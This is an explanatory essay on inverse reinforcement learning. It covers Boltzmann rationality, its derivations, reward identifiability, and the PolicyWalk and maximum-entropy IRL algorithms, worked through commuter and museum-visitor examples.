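# Inferring rewards from boundedly rational people: Boltzmann rationality, hierarchical planning and the cost of a wrong human model

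## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a score for how good each step is, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the highest total. The right score is obvious for chess (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) but not for driving a car or clearing a table. Many people can demonstrate those tasks, though, and IRL infers the reward from their demonstrations. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures.

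Demonstrators have limited time, memory and ability to calculate, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Inferring a reward from that behaviour requires assumptions about how people's wants and limits lead to their actions. If those assumptions are wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong no matter how much data there is.

### States, actions and values

Most work in the field describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action.

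A visitor is leaving a museum for her hotel. A tram goes straight there in 5 minutes. A bus takes 10 minutes to reach the station, where she can either walk (10 minutes) or wait for the hotel's shuttle (20 minutes in all). The states are museum, station and hotel. Every transition is certain; if the tram broke down one day in ten, the MDP would give probability 0.9 to reaching the hotel and 0.1 to staying at the museum.

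A reward function assigns a number to each state and action and represents what the person wants. If the visitor cares only about time and loses 1 unit of reward for every ten minutes, the tram gets −0.5, the bus −1, the walk −1 and the shuttle −2. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the tram" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin between tram and bus, and walk from the station". A trajectory is one run through the MDP, such as museum, bus, station, walk, hotel, which has a total reward of −2.

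The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s now and acting in a stated way afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

An action's value depends on what the person does afterwards. With γ = 1, the bus is worth −1 − 1 = −2 to a visitor who will then walk, and −1 − 2 = −3 to one who will then wait for the shuttle. (With γ = 0.9, the first figure becomes −1.9.) The optimal action value assumes that the visitor acts optimally from the next step on, so it is −2 for the bus, which is worse than −0.5 for the tram. Real people do not always act optimally in later steps, and some of the more realistic models of human choice differ from the standard ones in what they assume about those steps.

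### Bayes' rule and the human model

Suppose an observer knows everything about the MDP except the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as an unknown quantity and the person's actions as evidence about it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to": one divides by whatever number makes the probabilities of all candidate rewards add up to 1. The last term is the prior, the observer's opinion before seeing anything. For a task with a goal in it, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most states have a low reward and a few have a high one.

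The middle term is the probability that a person with a given reward function would have behaved as observed. It is the human model, an assumed map from a reward function to behaviour. When the person's policy stays the same over time, the term is a product with one factor for each observed step.

The inferred reward can depend heavily on the human model. Before the observer sees the visitor take the bus, he considers two rewards equally likely: time only, or time plus a liking for the view from the bus. Under his human model, she takes the bus with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. After one bus ride, the probability that she likes the view is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and a second ride raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9. If he instead models her as someone who has never heard of the tram, she takes the bus with probability 1 whether or not she likes the view,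 so both rewards remain equally likely after any number of rides.

Inferring a reward from someone's actions requires a model of how they choose actions given a reward. In Bayesian inference, this model provides the likelihood, which is multiplied by the prior. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that every IRL algorithm, Bayesian or not, needs such a model, and that most use one of three: perfect optimality; Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely; or maximal causal entropy, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

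Imitation learning avoids much of this by fitting the person's policy directly and copying it. This is enough for many engineering jobs. Skalse and Abate remark that even when engineers use IRL as a tool for imitation, they need not care whether the inferred reward matches what the demonstrator intended.

But a policy may not work outside the environment where the person followed it. If the tram closes for repairs, the policy "always take the tram" is useless, but anyone who knows that the visitor cares only about travel time can work out that she should take the bus and walk. Ramachandran and Amir give this as a main reason for learning rewards, because a reward can be used to compute a new policy when the environment changes. Economists rely on the same property to predict the effects of measures that no government has tried. Rawat and Rust use the example of Denmark, where the tax on new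 cars has been so high and steady for so long that past behaviour alone reveals little about what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and cut emissions. The largest machine-learning application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

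The other reason to infer the reward is that the person may be making mistakes. If the visitor waits for the shuttle because she has misjudged the walk, a copy of her policy will wait too, whereas a planner that has her reward can send her on foot. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits Syed and Schapire (2007) with showing that a learned policy might even outperform the human's own. But the visitor's gain depends on the observer recognising her wait as a mistake, because if he takes it for a considered choice, he will conclude that she likes shuttles.

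### From optimal demonstrators to bounded ones

The first IRL algorithms did not allow for human mistakes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), likewise treated the expert as trying to maximise a reward, which they assumed was a weighted sum of known features. In Bayes' rule, a human model that assumes strict optimality gives probability zero to every suboptimal action. A single wait for the shuttle then rules out "time only" permanently, because later evidence can only multiply a probability that is already zero.

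The assumption may be accurate enough for a skilled demonstrator on a short task. As a description of people in general, it had already been challenged in economics decades earlier. The textbook "economic man" knows his alternatives, has a stable and complete ranking of outcomes, and can calculate which alternative leads to the best one. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, found no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that they simplify by considering only some of the alternatives, sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and stopping when they find something good enough. In chess, Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions that he tried, he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly won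 positions. Choosing as well as limited time, memory and computation allow is now called bounded rationality.

In another of Simon's examples, a man selling his house has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price, and offers reach him one at a time. He takes the first acceptable offer, $16,000, though a later buyer would have paid $25,000. An observer who assumes he sold optimally will infer that he was in a hurry or expected no better offer. If the observer instead assumes that he takes the first acceptable offer, they can infer only that his acceptable price was no higher than $16,000.

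Random noise differs from systematic error, which is a departure from the best choice that recurs in the same situations. Suppose the visitor prefers the tram but absent-mindedly boards the bus one day in five. Over a hundred days she still takes the tram about eighty times, and her preference becomes clearer the more days the observer sees. A visitor who would prefer the tram but has never heard of it takes the bus every day. If the observer's human model allows only for noise, each extra day makes him surer of the wrong reward, because a hundred slips in a row are almost impossible and the only other explanation he has is that she prefers the bus.

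Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, say that the three standard human models all essentially treat behaviour as "noisily optimal". Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2026) make much the same criticism, using the example of someone who is still finding out which films he likes and tries several genres before settling on thrillers. His early choices are poor by the standard of his eventual taste, but he made them to explore. A recommendation system that treats them as noisy evidence of a settled preference will misjudge him.

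### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even an observer with a correct human model and unlimited data cannot, in general, determine the reward completely. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration by an optimal person. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it with a heuristic that prefers the reward that most distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir keep all the candidate rewards and assign probabilities to them. In their example, a person keeps returning to a state from which they may move by chance to either of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this behaviour.

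Two changes to a reward are harmless in a more interesting way. The first is rescaling. If ten minutes cost the visitor 2 units and not 1, every value doubles and the tram is still best. (For someone who slips at random the scale does leave a trace, in how often she slips.) The second is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the state the person arrives in, minus the potential of the state she leaves:

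R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, on which the reward may now depend as well.

If the station has a potential of 2, the museum and the hotel have 0, and γ stays at 1, the bus ride earns −1 + 2 = 1, the walk −1 − 2 = −3 and the shuttle −2 − 2 = −4. Bus and walk together still total −2, the tram still earns −0.5, and walking still beats the shuttle by 1, because the station's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. The visitor's choices stay the same, although the new rewards look like those of someone who loves arriving at the station and hates leaving it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that rescaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the MDP. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank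 all policies identically in a given MDP exactly when they differ by rescaling, by shaping, and by shifts of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that leave the action's average reward unchanged.

The observer can use either version of the reward while the town stays the same. Rawat and Rust point out that problems arise when the town changes, which is the situation that made rewards worth inferring. Suppose the observer has stored the shaped reward as one number per state and action, so that boarding the bus at the museum earns 1. The bus company then extends the line to the hotel door, still ten minutes away. The visitor should still take the tram under her true reward, −0.5 against −1, but the bus scores higher under the stored numbers, 1 against −0.5, because there is no longer a walk from the station to cancel the 2 units added by shaping. Recomputing the shaping for the new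 destination would fix this, but the observer has only the totals and cannot tell which part of them is shaping.

Observing the same person in a second environment helps identify the reward. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) offers a general framework for understanding such gains. Cao and colleagues' proof assumes that the human model is known. If the observer must learn the model from the same behaviour, there is a further, much worse ambiguity between the model and the reward.

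### A commuter and five taxi rides

A single choice with no later steps isolates the human model from the effects of shaping. A commuter who could cycle, walk or take a taxi home takes the taxi on five days. Every ten minutes again reduces the reward by 1 unit. Reward A counts only time, and reward B also adds 1 for riding in a taxi.

| Way home | Minutes | Value under reward A | Value under reward B |
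|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Taxi | 15 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Walking | 30 | −3 | −3 |

Which reward the five rides support depends on how the commuter makes his choices. If he always does what is best for him, the first ride rules out reward A, because under A he would have cycled. If he sometimes makes mistakes, one ride is only weak evidence against A, since the taxi is just half a unit worse than the bicycle under that reward, and the observer has to consider how likely five rides are. If he chose the taxi on the first day and then repeated the choice out of habit, the five rides may not count as five separate pieces of evidence.

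## The Boltzmann choice rule and where it comes from

To work out how likely the commuter's taxi rides are under each reward, most researchers use the Boltzmann rule, under which a person in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

Here exp(x) is e to the power x, and the sum runs over all the actions b available to the person. Exponentials are always positive, so every action has some chance of being chosen, and dividing by the sum makes the chances add up to 1. The rule is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, who used the same formula to describe how gas molecules spread over energy levels. Economists call the formula the multinomial logit, and computer scientists call it softmax.

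The number β (beta) is the rationality parameter. Its effect is easiest to see in the odds between two actions:

P(a | s) / P(b | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)))

Under reward A, which counts only time, the bicycle is worth −1, the taxi −1.5 and walking −3. With β = 2, the three exponentials are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.002, and dividing each by their sum gives the probability that the commuter chooses that option. The table gives the probabilities for other values of β.

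| β | Bicycle | Taxi | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |

At β = 0 the values have no influence and the choice is random. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Large errors become rare at much lower values of β than small ones do. At β = 2 the commuter still takes the taxi on about one day in four, losing five minutes, but he walks on only one day in 76, losing twenty. A negative β would make worse actions more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call such a person anti-rational.

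The formula depends only on the product of β and the values. If β doubles to 4 and every reward is halved, the exponents are still −2, −3 and −6, and the commuter behaves as before. An observer therefore cannot separate how much he cares about time from how carefully he chooses. If a neighbour with the same three ways home chooses with the probabilities in the row for β = 0.5, he may be four times as careless as the commuter, or he may be equally careful and mind a lost minute only a quarter as much. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention, either by setting β to 1 or by choosing a unit of reward, as the commuter example does by making ten minutes worth 1 unit.

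Adding the same number to the value of every alternative also leaves the probabilities unchanged. As Rawat and Rust put it, the log odds reveal only the differences between action values, not their levels.

### Versions of the rule for sequences of choices

The commuter makes only one choice. When one choice leads to another, the modeler must decide which action values go into the exponent, and papers that use the term "Boltzmann rationality" differ on this. The museum visitor example shows how much the decision matters. As before, her rewards are −0.5 for the tram, −1 for the bus ride, −1 for the walk from the station and −2 for the shuttle, and β is 1.

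Ramachandran and Amir use the action values of the optimal policy, under which the bus has a value of −2. The visitor may make a mistake in her current choice, but she values each action as if she would make no mistakes afterwards.

In a self-consistent version, the visitor allows for her own later mistakes. By the Boltzmann rule, she will walk from the station with probability 0.73 and wait for the shuttle with probability 0.27, so arriving at the station is worth −1.27 and taking the bus is worth −2.27. Cundy and Filan (2018) use this version in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the visitor's case, one can compute the values by working backwards from the hotel. But when a person can return to an earlier state, the values and the policy depend on each other. Cundy and Filan note that more than one policy may then fit the definition, although this caused them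 no trouble in practice.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) defines a single probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions, in which each trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). The visitor's three trajectories have total rewards of −0.5 (tram), −2 (bus and walk) and −3 (bus and shuttle). The probability that she takes the bus is the sum of the last two trajectories' probabilities.

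In 2010 Ziebart and two co-authors introduced maximum causal entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is: it is 0 when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. A person who follows this model maximises her reward plus 1/β times the entropy of each choice she makes. Her choices then follow the Boltzmann rule with "soft" action values:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

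V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

For the station, V is log(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = −0.69. This is higher than the −1 she gets from walking, because the bonus adds value for having two actions she might take there.

| Version | Value of the bus | Probability of taking the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | −2 | 0.18 |
| Self-consistent action values | −2.27 | 0.15 |
| Whole trajectories | −2 and −3 | 0.23 |
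| Maximum causal entropy | −1.69 | 0.23 |

Applying the rule to whole trajectories gives the same probabilities here as maximum causal entropy, as it always does when every transition is certain. Both give more probability to actions that keep many routes open. If all three of the visitor's trajectories had the same total reward, each would have probability 1/3, and she would take the bus two times in three. If the rule used optimal action values instead, the tram and the bus would each have probability 1/2, and the two bus routes would have 1/4 each. Rawat and Rust call this second result label bias and count it against Ramachandran and Amir's version. It is a bias only if people choose among complete routes. A visitor who decides between tram and bus at the museum, and thinks about the station when she gets there, would take each half the time.

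### Why whole trajectories misread a gamble

The trajectory and causal-entropy versions of the rule no longer agree when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the commuter is choosing between his bicycle and a ferry. Half the time the ferry is about to leave and he gets home in 5 minutes; otherwise the trip takes 35 minutes. He finds out which only at the pier. The ferry takes 20 minutes on average, so its value is −2, compared with −1 for the bicycle. With β = 2, any version based on action values gives a probability of 0.12 that he takes the ferry.

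The trajectory version treats the fast ferry and the slow ferry as separate trajectories. A natural way to include chance is to multiply each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its chance events. The bicycle then has a weight of 0.135, the fast ferry 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184, and the slow ferry less than 0.001. The commuter takes the ferry with probability 0.58, and the ferry is fast on nearly all of those trips instead of half of them, because the calculation treats the ferry's speed as his choice. A larger β makes this error worse, because the trajectory version comes to favour any gamble whose best outcome beats the safe alternative, even if that outcome has a one-in-a-million chance.

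An observer who uses this version will misjudge what people want. Suppose a commuter takes the ferry on 58 per cent of days. Under the trajectory version, his behaviour is consistent with caring only about time, but the version with action values implies that he enjoys the crossing enough to make up for about eleven and a half minutes of travel.

Rawat and Rust trace the error to the 2008 method's use of trajectory entropy, which includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the person's choices. Maximising it makes the modelled person risk-seeking. Causal entropy counts only the unpredictability of each action given what the person knows when she takes it. Before the causal version appeared, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) had already worked on extending their approach to random outcomes in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. Jeon and colleagues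 avoid the problem by averaging the reward over the trajectories an alternative can lead to before exponentiating.

### From the choice axiom and from hidden tastes

Nothing so far explains why the probabilities should be exponential in the values. One could equally assume that people choose the best option nine times out of ten and otherwise pick at random, which would make a serious mistake as likely as a minor one. Researchers have derived the exponential form in four ways, each of which needs a different assumption about the person or the observer.

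In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the odds of choosing one alternative over another do not depend on what else is available. If the commuter takes the bicycle 2.7 times as often as the taxi, that ratio stays the same whether or not he can also walk home. If no choice is ever certain, the axiom implies that each alternative has a positive weight, and that its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights of all the available alternatives.

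The axiom doesn't specify how the weights depend on rewards. To get the exponential, we must also assume that the odds between two options are a function f of only the difference in their values. The odds of bicycle against taxi, times the odds of taxi against walking, must equal the odds of bicycle against walking. So f(x) × f(y) = f(x + y), and the only continuous positive functions that satisfy this have the form exp(βx). If the odds depended on the ratio of the two values instead of their difference, the same argument would give a power law.

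Economists call the axiom's main consequence the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For a single choice, the Boltzmann rule always satisfies this principle, because the odds formula contains only the two alternatives being compared. People sometimes violate the principle, but Cundy and Filan mistakenly list it as one that the Boltzmann rule violates.

The second route assumes no randomness in the person. In a random-utility model, the value of each alternative is the sum of a part Q(a) that the observer can work out and a part ε(a) that only the person knows, such as how tired he is or whether it looks like rain. He always picks the alternative with the highest total. McFadden (1973) developed the model for single choices. If the hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve used for extreme values) with scale σ, the choices the observer sees follow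 the Boltzmann rule exactly, with β = 1/σ.

In the proof, each alternative has a clock that rings at time exp(−(Q(a) + ε(a))/σ), so the alternative with the highest Q(a) + ε(a) rings first. With Gumbel noise, each clock behaves like an atom that decays at a constant rate, exp(Q(a)/σ). If the clocks are independent, the chance that a given one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. For the commuter with β = 2, the hidden part of each alternative has a standard deviation worth about 6.4 minutes of travel.

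Rust (1987) extended the model to sequences of choices, and this extension is the basis of dynamic discrete choice. New hidden parts of the reward arrive at every step, as the person expects. Being at the station is therefore worth more to the museum visitor than the action that is best there on average, because she can see how she feels before choosing between the walk and the shuttle. Averaging over her possible moods gives the same logarithmic formula for V as maximum causal entropy, and therefore the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust prefer this reading because they see no clear reason why people should value the entropy of their own policy. In Rust's model, the entropy bonus is the average of the rewards that the observer cannot see.

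Modellers use the Gumbel distribution largely because it makes the calculations easy. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and explain that other natural choices, such as normally distributed noise, give no such formula and need heavy computation. They say the same of the assumption that hidden parts are unrelated from one step to the next. A wet week would violate that assumption, since rain that makes the taxi more attractive on Monday probably does so on Tuesday too.

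The formula and the commuter's record of trips are the same whether the randomness is a mistake or a hidden taste, but the distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help him. Suppose he follows the rule with β = 2, and an assistant makes him cycle every day. If his taxi rides were mistakes, the assistant saves him an average of 1.6 minutes a day. If he took taxis on the days when a taxi suited him, his choices had been worth −0.84 on average, compared with −1 for always cycling, so the assistant leaves him worse off by the equivalent of 1.6 minutes a day.

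### From satisficing and from the cost of deliberation

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. They model this by assuming that the person's average reward falls short of the best by a fixed amount ε (unrelated to the hidden tastes above). Many probability distributions have the same average loss. To choose among them, Jeon and colleagues use the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least predictable distribution that fits what is known and so avoids adding further assumptions.

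The Boltzmann rule comes from a standard constrained optimisation, which maximises −Σ p(a) log p(a) while holding Σ p(a)r(a) at the best reward minus ε and the sum of the probabilities at 1. With β as the multiplier on the reward constraint, setting the derivative for each p(a) to zero gives log p(a) = βr(a) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann rule. Each average loss ε corresponds to one β. The commuter who loses 1.6 minutes on average has β = 2, one who loses 5.2 minutes has β = 0.5, and one who loses 8.3 minutes is choosing at random. Larger losses require a negative β, up to a limit of 20 minutes for someone who always walks.

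Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. That holds for their definition, which constrains only the average loss, but Simon's satisficers require every choice to meet a threshold, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose a commuter accepts any trip under twenty minutes and always thinks of the taxi first. He takes the taxi every day, never walks, and loses five minutes a trip. The Boltzmann rule with the same average loss has β of about 0.55, and under it he would cycle on 48 per cent of days, take the taxi on 36 per cent and walk on 16 per cent. The principle of maximum entropy gives the distribution an observer should assume when he knows only the average loss, but it is not evidence that people spread their choices out in this way.

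The fourth derivation starts from the person's limited capacity to process information. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model someone who weighs the expected value of a choice against the resources needed to process information when making it. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) gives the physical intuition that every real decision-maker is a physical system, so processing information always involves a physical process that uses resources.

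A person begins with a prior, p₀, which gives the probability of each action before any thought. Deliberation moves these probabilities to new ones, p, and *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes it in just these terms. The cost grows with the distance between the two, which the relative entropy measures. The person therefore maximises

Σ p(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a))

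and the solution is p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βQ(a)). If all actions are equally likely at first, this is the Boltzmann rule, and 1/β is the price of one unit of processing. When processing is free, the person simply maximises expected value. When it is very expensive, he stays with his prior.

For the commuter with β = 2, a unit of processing counts the same as five extra minutes of travel. If he starts out indifferent, his average trip without any thinking is 18.3 minutes. Thinking until his probabilities reach 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 shortens the average to 11.6 minutes and takes processing equivalent to 2.3 minutes of travel. Thinking further, until he was certain to cycle, would save only another 1.6 minutes and take processing equivalent to another 3.2, so he stops.

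The observer's inference depends heavily on the assumption of an even prior. Suppose habit gives the commuter a prior of 0.8 for the taxi and 0.1 each for cycling and walking. With the same β and the same wish to save time, he takes the taxi on 74 per cent of days. An observer who assumes an even prior will infer a liking for taxis worth about ten minutes a ride. Habit could explain the five rides in the same way.

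Rawat and Rust discuss a related derivation by Matejka and McKay (2015), in which the person does not yet know what the alternatives are worth and gathers information about them before choosing. If gathering information carries a penalty based on entropy and the person gathers it optimally, the choices again take the softmax form. The result covers a single decision. Rawat and Rust explain that extending it to a sequence of decisions would require including the person's changing beliefs among the states of the world.

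### Whether the rule describes limited computation

The rule's exponent contains exact action values, even though the rule is often presented as a model of bounded rationality and two of these derivations are explicitly about people with limited powers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues object that the rule does not reflect humans' bounded rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of the reward or of the action values. They also point out that the rule models only a failure to optimise, not learning or exploration.

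The Boltzmann rule requires a person to know the values of their actions, which is hard in a long task. A chess player who followed the version with optimal action values would have to know the value of every legal move under perfect play, which means solving the game, and would then sometimes choose a move they knew was worse. The versions with self-consistent or soft values are no easier, since the player must also work out the effect of all the later randomness. By Rawat and Rust's formula, even a small problem with 1,000 states and 5 actions takes on the order of five million arithmetic operations for one round of updating the values, and the calculation needs many rounds.

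Ortega and Braun's penalty on processing does not remove the difficulty. They penalise the person for making his choice more selective, but the values Q(a) are already in the expression he maximises, and there is no penalty for finding them. Matejka and McKay come closer to a real limit on knowledge, because their decision-maker must gather information about what the alternatives are worth and is penalised for doing so. But they assume he gathers it optimally, and finding the best plan for gathering information can be harder than the original choice.

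One can defend the rule as a description of how often people choose each option, whether or not they compute exponentials. Cundy and Filan cite studies that have used it to explain how people bet and where they look in advertisements. The random-utility proof also supplies a process that needs no exact values. Let ε(a) now be the error in the commuter's estimate of how good an alternative is, instead of a hidden taste. He roughly guesses the value of each way home and takes the one that looks best. If the errors are independent Gumbel noise of equal spread, his choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, even though he never knows the true values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' objection therefore applies to a person who works out the values and then randomises, but it is too strong as a claim about everyone whose behaviour fits the rule.

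This defence requires errors that are independent from one choice to the next, centred on the true values (or all off by the same amount), and no larger for one alternative than for another. Limited computation tends to produce errors that don't meet these conditions. Suppose two chess moves both lose the queen, one at once and the other through a combination eight moves long. The Boltzmann rule makes them equally likely because they are equally bad, and takes no account of how hard each mistake is to see. A player who looks three moves ahead will almost always avoid the first, but will play the second whenever it looks attractive and will do so again the next time the position arises.

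Maximum entropy provides a more modest defence of the Boltzmann rule, as the rule an observer should use if all he knows about the person is an average loss. Under the same principle, an observer who knows more must add that knowledge as a constraint. If he learns that the commuter never considers walking, for example, he gets a Boltzmann rule over only the bicycle and the taxi.

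## Inferring a reward with the Boltzmann rule

With a choice rule, the observer can work out how strongly the commuter's five taxi rides favour one reward over the other. Reward A counts only travel time, and reward B also adds 1 for riding in a taxi. The observer initially considers them equally likely and assumes β = 2. With this β, the commuter takes the taxi with probability 0.265 under A and 0.727 under B, so each ride favours B by about 2.74 to 1. Five rides favour B by 2.74⁵, or about 155 to 1, which raises its probability to 99.4 per cent.

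An observer who assumes β = 0.5 expects many more slips. The two probabilities are then 0.363 and 0.484, so each ride favours B by only 1.33 to 1, and after five rides the observer gives B a probability of about 81 per cent.

| Assumed β | Odds for B from one ride | Probability of B after one ride | After five rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% | 81% |
| 2 | 2.74 to 1 | 73% | 99.4% |
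| 10 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

The rides are the same in every row, but β determines how much the observer learns from each one. When β is zero, the observer learns nothing, because the commuter would choose at random regardless of what he wanted. When β is 10, a single ride makes the observer nearly certain of the commuter's reward. If the commuter cares only about time and took the taxi by mistake, the observer is 99.3 per cent sure of the wrong reward.

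### PolicyWalk

The commuter example has two candidate rewards and no later steps to plan for. An MDP with twenty states and ten possible rewards for each state has 10²⁰ candidates, and the observer must compute a plan for each one to work out how likely the behaviour was. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample from the candidates with PolicyWalk, an algorithm that takes a random walk through the possible rewards and, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability.

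The algorithm takes as input the MDP without its reward, the observed state-action pairs, a prior, a value of β and a step size.

1. Pick a reward at random from a grid of possible rewards and compute the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward, one grid step away.
3. Compute the action values of the current policy under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the one the policy prescribes, re-plan, starting from the old policy.
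4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the proposed and current rewards. If the proposed reward is more probable, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the walk could move only between rewards A and B, after five taxi rides and with β = 2. It would always accept a move from A to B but would accept a move from B to A one time in 155, so it would spend 99.4 per cent of its steps at B, matching B's posterior probability. With β = 0.5, it would accept a move from B to A about one time in four and spend 81 per cent of its steps at B.

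The output is a list of visited rewards, and their average estimates the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior, so an assistant can choose its policy by planning only once more, using the average.

Their formula for the posterior treats the denominators of the Boltzmann rule as a constant that cancels when the algorithm compares two rewards, but the denominators depend on the reward. Without them, each taxi ride would favour B by e², or 7.4 to 1, instead of 2.74 to 1. It would also favour, by the same ratio, a reward that adds 1 to every way home, although that reward predicts the same behaviour as A. An implementer should restore the denominators, which takes little extra work because the algorithm has already computed the action values.

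Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks as the number of states grows. They regard this condition as harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but rescaling changes the Boltzmann probabilities. If β stays the same, tiny rewards describe someone who chooses almost at random, so the guarantee covers a case in which each observation carries little information.

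The PolicyWalk experiments used simulated demonstrators on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator was a learning algorithm stopped a little short of the optimal policy, and the other maximised its reward over a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than the task required. PolicyWalk recovered more accurate rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule, so the result is some evidence that the method tolerates mild departures from it.

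### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues look for a single best-fitting reward instead of a distribution over rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, so the unknowns are a few weights and not a separate number for every state. Their algorithm takes in the demonstrated trajectories, the features and the MDP, and it returns the weights. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. That direction, the gradient, has a simple form:

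gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The observed counts are averages over the demonstrations, and the expected counts are what the model predicts for a person with the current weights. If the demonstrators make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down.

Suppose the commuter takes the taxi on 12 days out of 20, an observed count of 0.6 rides a day. With β still at 2 and the penalty for time still at 1 unit per ten minutes, let w be the unknown weight on riding in a taxi. At w = 0 the expected count is 0.265, so the gradient is 0.6 − 0.265 = 0.335. Adding the gradient to w raises the expected count to 0.41, and the next step raises w to 0.52 and the count to 0.51. The weight settles at 0.71, where the expected count matches the observed 0.6. The inferred liking for taxis is equivalent to saving about seven minutes a ride.

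If he takes the taxi every day, the observed count is 1 and the expected count is always below 1, so the weight rises without limit. In the Bayesian method, a prior prevents this. The update rule that Ziebart and colleagues use has a similar restraining effect.

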